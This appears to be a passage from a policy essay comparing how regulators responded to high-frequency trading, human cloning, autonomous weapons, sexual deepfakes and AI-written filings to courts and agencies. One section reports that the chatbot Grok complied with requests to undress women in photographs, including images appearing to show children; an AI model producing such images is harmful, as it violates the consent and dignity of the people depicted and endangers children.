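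Direct Edge started the programme on 1 June 2012 and ended it on 4 September without giving a reason. The TRADE's *Direct Edge message fee ends after no effect seen* reported that the charge had not affected the number of messages. Nasdaq's version gave more weight to offers far from the best price and charged up to a cent a share. Eric Scott Hunsader, whose company Nanex monitors exchange data, saw no fall in messages there either. He thought Direct Edge had set its limit too high. Arnuk called the schemes little more than a publicity stunt and wanted the SEC to impose a much larger fee.

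Hunsader thought the New York Stock Exchange had a better method. It limited quotes to around 300 a second, and in busy periods the rate stayed at about 290. The charges and the cap both create friction, but firms could not pay to exceed the cap.

Germany acted through legislation. Its High Frequency Trading Act took effect in May 2013, and two executives from the company that runs Eurex, a German futures exchange, described how it worked in the trade magazine Futures Industry in January 2014. The Act requires several things of exchanges and traders:

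- Each trader must keep a reasonable ratio between the volume it orders and the volume it trades, measured every month for each product. Eurex could fine violators up to €250,000 or exclude them.
- Exchanges must charge traders who make excessive use of their systems.
- High-frequency firms need a licence. The regulator's definition covers firms that trade automatically for themselves, use equipment built for speed and send more than 75,000 messages a day on average.
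- Traders must mark every order that an algorithm generates, so that the exchange can trace faulty or manipulative programs.

The Act left exchanges to set the ratios, which proved difficult. A dealer who keeps offering to buy and sell a rarely traded product is useful despite having a very high ratio, so Eurex gave such dealers different limits. It also set a minimum, because a trader who placed a few orders and made no trades would have an infinite ratio.

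The two executives justified the system-usage fee by the load on the exchange, since a program can send far more orders than a person can. They justified the order-to-trade ratio mainly by the integrity of the market, and the marking of algorithms by the need to catch manipulation. The Act therefore dealt partly with capacity and partly with abuse. Legislators also removed an earlier proposal to make traders leave each order in place for a minimum time.

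The American charges are weak evidence that capacity harms bring faster action. The exchanges responded within months, but their charges were so small that traders could ignore them, and no American regulator made message charges compulsory. An exchange can buy more computers to handle extra messages, and it earns money from the firms that send them. The fast and forceful response came after a crash that nearly cost investors a great deal of money, so the threat of losses may explain its speed better than the strain on the system.

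### IEX, *Flash Boys* and the later fines

The fairness complaint extended beyond flash orders. Brad Katsuyama, a bank executive, had noticed he could no longer buy all the shares his screen showed for sale. If it showed 100,000 shares of the chip company AMD in 2006, he could buy them all, but by 2008 he got only 60,000. When a large order is split across several exchanges, its parts arrive at slightly different times. A fast trader can see the first part and buy the remaining shares elsewhere, or withdraw its own offers, before the other parts arrive.

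In October 2013 Katsuyama launched IEX, a trading platform that delayed every message to or from it by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. That was long enough for the rest of a large order to reach the other exchanges first. IEX creates the delay by sending signals through 38 miles (61 kilometres) of coiled fibre-optic cable. Marti and colleagues give the delay as 350 milliseconds, which is a thousand times too long and would need about 70,000 kilometres of cable.

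IEX also refused to offer special order types or to rent fast traders space beside its computers, as other exchanges did. Although its share of trading stayed tiny, IEX showed that an exchange could operate without selling such advantages. The SEC approved it as a full exchange in June 2016.

Haim Bodek, a former high-frequency trader, became an SEC informant in 2011. He alleged that exchanges gave fast traders special order types, such as orders whose prices adjusted automatically as prices moved elsewhere. In March 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, began investigating services that exchanges sold to high-frequency traders. On 31 March the journalist Michael Lewis published *Flash Boys*, a book about Katsuyama and IEX. It topped the New York Times best-seller list for four weeks. Congress held four hearings on the subject that year.

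Marti and colleagues count at least 20 enforcement actions against trading venues over high-frequency trading between 2014 and 2016. Credit Suisse paid $84 million in fines and Barclays $70 million for claiming to protect customers from high-frequency traders on their private platforms while favouring those traders. BATS paid $14 million because the exchanges of Direct Edge, which it had taken over, had not accurately described their order types. The trading firm Latour paid $8 million for sending about 12.6 million illegal orders. Under this pressure, the New York Stock Exchange dropped 15 of its order types.

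These penalties mostly enforced existing duties, such as being honest with customers and describing an exchange's services accurately, and no new rule treated speed itself as unfair.

| Starting point | Response | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer's letter, July 2009 | Nasdaq and BATS stop flashing orders | 39 days | No |
| Schumer's letter, July 2009 | SEC proposes a ban | 55 days | No |
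| Schumer's letter, July 2009 | SEC adopts the ban | Never | Not applicable |
| Schumer's letter, July 2009 | Fine over Direct Edge's order types, January 2015 | 5½ years | Yes |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Pauses for individual shares | 35 days | Yes |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | SEC approves price bands | Almost 25 months | Yes |
| Knight's loss, August 2012 | Regulation SCI | 27 months | Yes |

The fine in the fourth row was for conduct that Schumer's letter did not mention, so it addressed his general complaint about fairness but not his specific one about flash orders. The table also compares a letter with a crash. Both were the kind of visible event that puts a problem on the agenda, but the crash was far more alarming.

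### Did the fairness complaint come first?

Marti and colleagues argue the reverse, that complaints about fairness came first and made the later regulation possible. They collected 1,512 articles on high-frequency trading from five large newspapers between 2009 and 2016, transcripts of nine congressional hearings, and 39 interviews with 29 people. From these they identified 140 people who had responded publicly to high-frequency trading. They used another 90,322 newspaper articles to measure how prominent each person was and how far each specialised in the subject.

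They could sort 56 of the 140 into groups. They focused mainly on "custodians", people who tried to protect fairness for small investors, and found three kinds. Eight "guardians" were famous politicians and commentators, such as Schumer and the economist Paul Krugman, who knew little about the technology. Seven "reformers", including Katsuyama, Bodek, Schneiderman and Lewis, found out how the exchanges were helping fast traders. The other nine were regulators. High-frequency traders resisted all of them, and 21 "challengers" wanted markets designed for pension funds and other large investors instead.

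The researchers divide the period into three phases, each of which began with an event that drew attention to the issue.

| Phase | Opening event | Who led | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Aleynikov's arrest | Guardians | Speed became a question of fairness |
| 2010–2014 | The flash crash | Reformers | Critics traced the problem to exchanges and their rules |
| 2014–2016 | *Flash Boys* | Regulators | Fines changed how exchanges and traders behaved |

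In their terms, the three groups built an "envelope" around the algorithms, which limited what went into and came out of a program without anyone needing to understand its code. Each group's work gave the next a reason to act and something to build on. The interviews include some direct evidence for this. One reformer said that Schumer's remarks about flash trading led him to investigate why speed gave some traders more choice. A former high-frequency trader said that *Flash Boys* pushed regulators to put more resources into investigations already under way and to produce results.

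Their strongest comparison is between at least 20 enforcement actions from 2014 to 2016 and none in the earlier phases. But they also mention fines against trading venues between 2010 and 2014, which they call insignificant in size, so "none" can't be quite right. In October 2011 the SEC (2011) also sanctioned Direct Edge's exchanges over weak controls that had led to trading losses and an outage. That case was about reliability, so they may have had grounds to leave it out. Investigations take years, and one of their interviewees noted that some of the fines were for problems dating back to 2010, so part of the jump after 2014 may come from work regulators began much earlier.

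The study's design also favours fairness. The researchers counted people as custodians only if they defended fairness for small investors, which would have excluded anyone who worked only on stability. They treat the flash crash as an event that drew attention to high-frequency trading, and they say almost nothing about the pauses, the price bands or the Market Access Rule, which were binding and came before the fines the study describes.

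The crash explains why the pauses came within weeks and why the SEC moved on to price bands. It does not explain why exchanges gave up flash orders in 2009, nine months before the crash, or why regulators later went after order types and misleading promises. Marti and colleagues' account explains both. It may also explain some of the stability rules, since the SEC had begun its wider review of high-frequency trading after the fairness complaint and proposed the Market Access Rule during that review.

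The influence also ran in the other direction, because press coverage of high-frequency trading jumped after the crash and gave the reformers an audience. The researchers do not claim that fairness must always come first, and they expect that in other fields regulators might restrict a technology before anyone has made a moral argument for doing so.

The claim about timing depends more on the dates of the binding acts than on the order of the complaints. The fairness complaint came nearly ten months before the stability complaint and had wide support, including a senator's, but the SEC never adopted the rule its supporters wanted. The stability complaint led to a binding rule in 35 days. This supports the claim, although the exchanges wanted the trading pauses and investors had just seen prices collapse.

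### Warnings about AI trading

In 2023 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, warned that artificial intelligence could cause a financial crisis if many firms relied on the same AI model or data source, because they might all sell at once. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, found that regulators and legislators had done little about the warning in the year that followed. He pointed to the flash crash and to a 6 percent overnight fall in the British pound in 2016, which analysts blamed partly on algorithms. In early 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft mistakenly forecast that a measure of its profits would rise by 500 basis points (5 percentage points) instead of 50. Its shares rose by about 60 percent in after-hours trading before people spotted the error.

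The economist Tyler Cowen does not accept the warning, which depends on firms using only a few AI models. He expects the number of models to grow, and with it the variety of trading strategies, which would make a crash less likely. The International Monetary Fund was more worried, and in October 2024 it asked regulators to make investment funds and other nonbank financial firms disclose more about their use of AI.

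In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on firms' use of "predictive data analytics". Its purpose was fairness, and it would have required brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest when they used such technology to deal with investors. Frazier thought it might also reduce excessive reliance on algorithms. More than a dozen members of Congress complained that its definition of the technology was so broad that it covered spreadsheets.

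The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others in June 2025. According to Global Trading's *SEC takes hatchet to payment for order flow, best execution proposals*, one of the 13 would have extended Regulation SCI to large brokers, the kind of firm Knight had been. To revive either idea, the SEC would have to issue a new proposal.

Traders who use AI must still obey the rules that followed the flash crash. Price bands stop AI programs, like any others, from trading shares at absurd prices, and brokers must check the programs' orders before they reach an exchange. These rules can interrupt a rush to sell, but they don't stop firms from relying on the same model, which was the danger Gensler had described.

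## Human cloning, autonomous weapons and sexual deepfakes: objections that did not rest on volume

Faxes, robocalls, spam and automated trading all involved huge numbers of messages, so it is hard to know how much the volume strengthened principled objections to them. Human cloning, weapons that choose their own targets and faked sexual images are a better test, because none of them overloaded a shared system. People objected to human clones before anyone had made one, and a single faked sexual image wrongs the person in it. If institutions always respond slowly to principled objections, they should have been slow in all three cases.

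The first binding measure on human cloning came nine days after the news that prompted it, while diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on any binding rules. Part of the difference lies in who stood to lose from a ban, whether officials already had a tool such as a budget, a criminal statute or a treaty forum, and how easily they could define what to forbid.

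### Dolly and the funding ban

On 23 February 1997 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of a mammary gland cell from the adult, and a surrogate ewe carried the embryo. The nucleus holds nearly all of a cell's genes, so the lamb, Dolly, had nearly all the same genes as the adult. The technique, called *somatic cell nuclear transfer*, might also work in people, so President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel he had recently appointed, to report on human cloning within 90 days.

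Without waiting for the answer, Clinton (1997) directed on 4 March, in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, that no federal money go to human cloning. This came nine days after the Observer's story, whereas the SEC took 35 days to approve trading pauses after the flash crash. The delay is far longer if counted from the first complaint. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Considerations*, a chapter of its report, discusses an argument against human cloning that the philosopher Hans Jonas published in 1974.

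Clinton's reasons for banning federal funding of human cloning were mostly moral. In *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), he said that any discovery touching on human creation was a matter of "morality and spirituality as well". This principled objection led to a binding act faster than almost any capacity harm has.

The ban also disrupted very little. Clinton told reporters that, as far as he knew, no government-funded project was working on human cloning. He could act alone because he directed the agencies that spent the money, and he had already told the National Institutes of Health in 1994 not to pay for creating human embryos for research. Congress had since written similar limits into its spending laws. The memorandum closed the remaining gaps by covering embryos intended for implantation and agencies outside the health department.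 Private clinics could still try to clone humans, and Clinton could only ask them to hold off.

Harold Varmus, who directed the National Institutes of Health, doubted that there was much commercial interest in cloning people. He also predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* that the order "takes the pressure off any need to legislate". If he was right, issuing the order quickly helped to prevent legislation.

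### The commission's reasons

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission reported in June 1997 that it was morally unacceptable for anyone to try to create a child by cloning. Its members agreed on this because the technique was not yet safe, as they explained in *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), although the wording suggests a principled objection.

Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts. A similar success rate in people would mean hormone treatment for many egg donors, repeated miscarriages and possibly children with severe abnormalities. Some witnesses thought even this did not justify a ban, since parents who know they may pass on a serious genetic disease are free to have children. The law professor John Robertson argued that an attempt at cloning could count as an experiment for the child's benefit, because the child would otherwise never exist. The commission replied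 that the same reasoning would excuse inflicting any amount of suffering on a child who would otherwise never have been conceived.

The members could not agree on the moral arguments. Jonas had claimed that a clone would grow up in the shadow of an earlier twin who had already lived a life with the same genes, and so would lose the sense of an open future. The bioethicist Leon Kass told them that cloning would turn a child into another manufactured object. On the other side, identical twins are different people, and a clone who felt bound by a twin's life would be acting on a false belief about genes. Parents also shape their children in many ways that nobody proposes to ban. The commission found the worries about a clone's future speculative and asked for more public debate.

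If cloning became as safe as ordinary conception, the safety complaint would end but Kass's would remain. The commission accepted this, and recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Pat Mooney, who led the campaign group RAFI, complained in a statement on the ETC Group's website that the commission had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues". But people with opposite moral views could all support a temporary ban on safety grounds. Because the ban rested on safety, the commission's advice is evidence of how institutions respond to predicted safety harms, since no child had yet been hurt.

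### A European treaty based on dignity

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, objected to human cloning on moral grounds. Its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It opened for signature on 12 January 1998, less than 11 months after the news about Dolly.

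The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) gives medical and psychological difficulties as one reason for banning human cloning, but it puts dignity first, so a safer technique would make no difference to the ban. It argues that deliberately making a genetic copy treats a person as an instrument for somebody else's purposes. It also considers a future case in which nobody would be using the clone in this way, and rejects it as a justification.

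The Council had just completed a convention on human rights and biomedicine, to which it could attach the protocol. It also kept the ban narrow. Cloning cells and tissue for medicine remained legal, and the Council left the status of embryos for another protocol and let each country define "human being". Governments that disagreed about embryo research could therefore sign the same text.

Nineteen states signed the cloning protocol on the first day, Baroness Hayman told the UK Parliament. Britain could not sign because it had not yet signed the convention itself and was still consulting on what the convention meant for research. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the protocol needed five ratifications to take effect. It entered into force in 2001, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*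 (1998). Denmark signed on the opening day, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* shows no Danish ratification. The response to Dolly therefore took about four years, though some countries had their own bans before then.

### Agreement without a law in Congress

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he would clone a human being. California had banned this in 1997, but federal law did not prohibit it. Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri introduced a bill that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Fuel for Cloning Issue*, "seemed a shoo-in" until support collapsed almost overnight.

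The trouble was that the same technique has two uses. In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor implants the cloned embryo so that a child will be born. In *therapeutic cloning*, researchers grow the embryo for a few days and take stem cells from it, hoping to make replacement tissue that matches the patient. Bond's bill prohibited the technique itself, and therefore both uses, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who made a human embryo that way.

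Medical researchers and patients therefore had something to lose. The American Cancer Society, in a letter that a senator read into the Congressional Record (1998), agreed that human cloning should not go ahead but urged the Senate to reject the bill. Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that 71 patient groups and scientific organisations and 27 Nobel laureates had objected. Bond's supporters needed 60 votes to begin debate and got 42, with 54 against.

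Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy offered a narrower bill that prohibited only implanting a cloned embryo to produce a child and would have lapsed after ten years. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* found that the biotechnology industry and researchers backed this bill, while anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives backed Bond's. It found no visible lobbying by anyone else. Neither bill became law.

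Congress tried for years to ban human cloning and failed. In 2001 the House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162, after rejecting an exception for therapeutic cloning by 249 to 178, according to *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet*. The ban's supporters gave up in the Senate in June 2002, well short of 60 votes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cloning Receives a Makeover*. The House passed another total ban in 2003, which also died in the Senate. By then, the Center for Public Integrity wrote, members had introduced some 44 cloning bills since Dolly the sheep was cloned, even though they widely agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal. In 2015 *The Threat of Human Cloning*, published by The New Atlantis, still called for a federal prohibition.

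A ban on implantation alone would have been easy to write, so the failure to pass one was not due to trouble defining what to prohibit. Supporters of the total ban believed that allowing cloned embryos in laboratories would inevitably lead to a cloned baby, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006). Many also thought that destroying an embryo was wrong in itself. Nearly everyone objected to cloning a baby, but that objection became tied to the dispute over embryos, which divided the country, and each side could block the other's bill.

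Congress was also under little pressure. The biotechnology industry opposed cloning people but told the Center for Public Integrity that a law was unnecessary, because of the funding ban and because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over any attempt. In 2001 the FDA investigated a West Virginia laboratory that belonged to Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards. Clonaid later announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced proof. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, so no scandal forced the Senate to settle the argument.

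### The UN declaration of 2005

The same dispute arose on a larger scale at the United Nations, where the General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. Costa Rica, supported by the United States and others, wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, Britain and others wanted one that let each country decide whether to allow therapeutic cloning.

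The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that in November 2003 the legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject of human cloning for two years. Belgium and Britain supported the delay, and the United States opposed it. The General Assembly took the matter up again a year later, and in March 2005 it adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning insofar as they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life.

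The UN declaration on human cloning is not binding, and several of the governments that voted against it said they would not change their policies. Singapore's delegate pointed out that countries still agreed unanimously on banning reproductive cloning (United Nations, 2005). Britain's delegate blamed the failure to agree on a treaty on the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit research.

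The cloning record is therefore strong evidence that principled objections are not always slow to produce action, but weaker evidence that they quickly produce strong laws. The quick measures burdened almost nobody, and the process stalled when a ban threatened research that patients and companies wanted.

### Autonomous weapons and the argument from dignity

An *autonomous weapon* identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013. Weeks later Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on weapons that could kill without human control.

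The campaign against autonomous weapons makes three kinds of objection. The first is about safety, because a machine may mistake a farmer for a soldier. The second is about responsibility, because it may be unclear whom to punish when this happens. The third is the principled objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it always picks the lawful target. On this view, a machine treats the person as an object to process because, unlike a soldier, it cannot understand what it means to end a life or choose to show mercy.

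Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who panic and take revenge. If he is right, the safety objection could become an argument for autonomous weapons, but the dignity objection would be unaffected. A harder challenge to the dignity objection is that a shell fired at a map reference gives its victims no individual consideration either. Supporters of a ban answer that a person chose to fire the shell and can be held to account for it. That answer relies partly on responsibility, which suggests that dignity alone may not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones.

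States had a treaty forum for autonomous weapons from the start. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, lets them add protocols against particular weapons. Its members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created a formal group of experts that began work in 2017. The group agreed on non-binding guiding principles in 2019. The US Defense Department had issued a directive in 2012 requiring commanders and operators to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's staff but regulates autonomous weapons rather than prohibiting them.

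### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. Their review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave them a chance to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

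The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, already covered autonomous weapons. Most participating governments thought this law had not been designed for automated targeting. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal over the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but the successive wordings of the proposal support his account.

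| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
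| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final wording gives the expert group until the end of 2028 to write a text, and only then will states decide whether to make it binding. Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, called this a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, regretted the outcome. More than 13 years after the campaign began, no binding international rule specifically covers autonomous weapons.

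Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines left this forum after it failed to agree on a ban, and concluded their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way would probably lack the states whose weapons matter most.

### Why blinding lasers were easier

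The same forum, under the same consensus rule, banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue nine years earlier, in 1986, but the ban still came before any army had used such weapons widely. It entered into force in 1998.

Opponents objected to blinding weapons mainly on principle. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so causing injury is not enough to make a weapon illegal. Opponents argued that deliberately blinding someone for life was cruel beyond any military need. That argument did not depend on how many people the weapons blinded.

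The protocol is also narrow, prohibiting only lasers specifically designed to blind the unaided eye permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind and had resisted a ban, but in September 1995 the Defense Department renounced weapons designed to blind permanently. It lost little by doing so, because it had other ways to disable an enemy.

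Autonomy is much harder to give up, and harder to define. It lets a weapon keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and react faster than its operator can. Since about 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A strict ban on machines that select their own targets would cover Phalanx, so many supporters of a treaty would prohibit only some autonomous weapons, such as those aimed at people, and restrict the rest. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives opponents much more wording to dispute than the laser ban did.

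### Sexual deepfakes before the federal law

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or audio recording that software has altered or created. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The technology site Motherboard reported the videos on 11 December. Reddit closed the main forum for such videos on 7 February 2018, 58 days after the report.

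Reddit's ban was private but binding on its users. It was a quick response to a complaint about consent, and only the forum's members lost anything. It did little to stop the videos, which moved to other sites. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent of them as non-consensual pornography.

Legislators could also build on existing law, since most states already made it a crime to share real intimate pictures without consent. Many of those laws did not cover fabricated pictures, which did not show the victim's own body. Virginia extended its law to faked images from July 2019, about 19 months after Motherboard's report. Later that year, California gave victims a right to sue. Many other states did not act until 2023 or later, and much of the early debate about deepfakes concerned elections.

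Two objections supported these laws. One is that deepfakes harm an identifiable victim, who may lose a job, face extortion or be afraid to go to school. The other is that using someone's face in this way without consent is wrong even if she never finds out. A person who makes a deepfake and keeps it on a private computer may cause none of those harms but, under the second objection, still wrongs her.

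Federal legislators responded to the harm done by sexual deepfakes. In 2023 boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas used AI to make nude pictures of their classmates, and some of the girls and their parents took the cases to Congress. In January 2024 faked sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread to millions of people on X. The House approved the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and it became law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including faked ones, without their consent. For a faked image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a duty that began a year after the signing.

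The federal response therefore took almost seven and a half years from the first press report. Legislators probably did not see the problem as urgent while the best-known victims were actresses. By 2023 free apps could produce sexual deepfakes in seconds, and the victims included children in ordinary schools. The growth in their number seems to have helped this complaint too, although no system was overloaded. Industry resistance does not explain the delay well, because Meta, Google and other large platforms supported the Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful material without checking it, but nobody had much interest in defending the images themselves, and the basic line was not hard to draw.

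### The Grok scandal of early 2026

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the network, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

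Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did the same a day later. Both acts were binding and came within about two weeks. Indonesia's communications minister called sexual deepfakes a violation of human rights and dignity. Both countries restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards. X first limited image generation to paying customers, which critics said merely put a price on the abuse. It then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

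Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Neither step was binding. Parliament had already made it a crime in 2025 to create a faked intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until early February, within weeks of the scandal. The offence does not require the maker to share the image or cause harm, so, unlike the American Act, it covers images kept on a private computer.

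The number of images, three million, added to the outrage, but X's computers handled the load easily, and more capacity would only have produced more pictures. Governments acted fast mainly because they had powers ready to use. Indonesia and Malaysia already blocked websites for pornography, and Britain only had to bring into force a law it had passed the year before. The company that stood to lose was also foreign to all three countries.

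## AI-written requests to courts, agencies and publishers

AI-written letters and claims often strain institutions without wronging anyone, unlike the sexual images that Grok made, which wronged the people in them but put little strain on X. For example, an official or a judge has to read each benefits appeal that somebody drafts with a chatbot, and thousands of these appeals can take more hours than the staff have.

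Courts, agencies and journals rarely had to limit how much people wrote to them, because writing was hard work. Schmitz and colleagues divide that work into learning the rules, completing the paperwork and coping with the stress of dealing with officials. Software can reduce all three, which tends to increase demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports from residents rose by 33 percent.

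In the simplest model, a person files a claim if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *B* is the sum at stake and *c* is the cost of filing. Suppose a claimant disputes €200 and writing the letter takes six hours, which she values at €15 each. The claim costs her €90, so it is worth filing only if her chance of winning is above 45 percent. If a chatbot cuts the work to half an hour, the cost falls to €7.50 and a chance of 4 percent is enough. The new claims will include many weak ones, but also some with a one-in-three chance of winning that claimants would previously have dropped because of the effort.

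The effort a message took was also evidence about its writer. The computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists 50 kinds of message that no longer provide this evidence, from grant proposals to dating-app messages. His best evidence is a Yale study of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site. Applicants who used AI got more replies, but the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 51 percent, and employers turned to work history instead. Employers could switch because they had other information about applicants, but a judge cannot set a claim aside just because the letter was easy to write.

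### The 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues split agentic flooding into two types. *Quantitative flooding* means more requests, and *qualitative flooding* means longer or more complicated ones. To find out whether either was happening, they scanned 13 areas of government in 12 countries, including Brazil, Japan, Germany and the United States. A language model with web search named 2,288 services that might be affected. Further rounds of AI research and review followed, and a person checked the results. A service entered the dataset only if it passed three tests:

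1. There was a specific, plausible way for AI to make the service cheaper to use.
2. Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
3. The agency itself or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change.

Fewer than one in 25 services passed all the tests, leaving 84 in 11 jurisdictions, and the third test removed the most. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent, and half showed both. In 87 percent, the cause was that people could easily produce text with AI, which they then submitted by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own.

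They don't claim causation or estimate how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But they argue that any other explanation would have to account for many separate agencies making the same mistake. That is a fair point, but the agencies may not have judged independently. Officials read the same news, and AI is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than understaffing or their own errors, and the third test selects for that explanation.

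Governments responded explicitly in 56 percent of the cases, mostly with narrow or non-binding steps such as guidance on using AI. In 17 percent they added friction, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 15 percent they made small redesigns, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is genuine. In 25 percent they introduced AI tools, including one in Brazil to detect fake medical certificates. These figures give the claim about capacity little support. Officials or outside observers had linked a change in demand to AI in every case, yet governments took no explicit action in nearly half of them, and much of their action in the rest was non-binding.

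### How hard it is to prove that AI wrote a lawsuit

American courts have better data than most agencies because their filings are public. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11 percent of cases involved people without a lawyer, but the share had risen to 16.8 percent by the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed level, the number without them rose by about 63 percent.

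The increase came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts. There was essentially no increase in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, order or other event that takes up the court's time.

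Shah and Levy then ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in cases, because everyone got access to chatbots at once, so there was no comparison group.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors are a weak basis for such figures. They wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers more often than others, which inflates the count. They also miss AI text that has been paraphrased, which lowers it. In one study, paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. Neither fault easily explains the trend, because Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period.

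Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary of research on four state courts, reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. To calibrate their tools, the researchers collected filings that judges had criticised for invented citations, which are almost certain signs of AI. They estimated how many other complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The true share may be higher, because people who check and rewrite a chatbot's draft probably produce text that looks less like the filings with invented citations.

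*The New Pro Se* (2026) used a third method, which scores a complaint's vocabulary and the variation in its sentence lengths. Compared with the period before AI, the share of suspicious complaints rose by 13.9 percent among those not written on standard forms and by 4.3 percent among those that were. The three studies' estimates of how much text AI wrote differ, but all found a clear rise.

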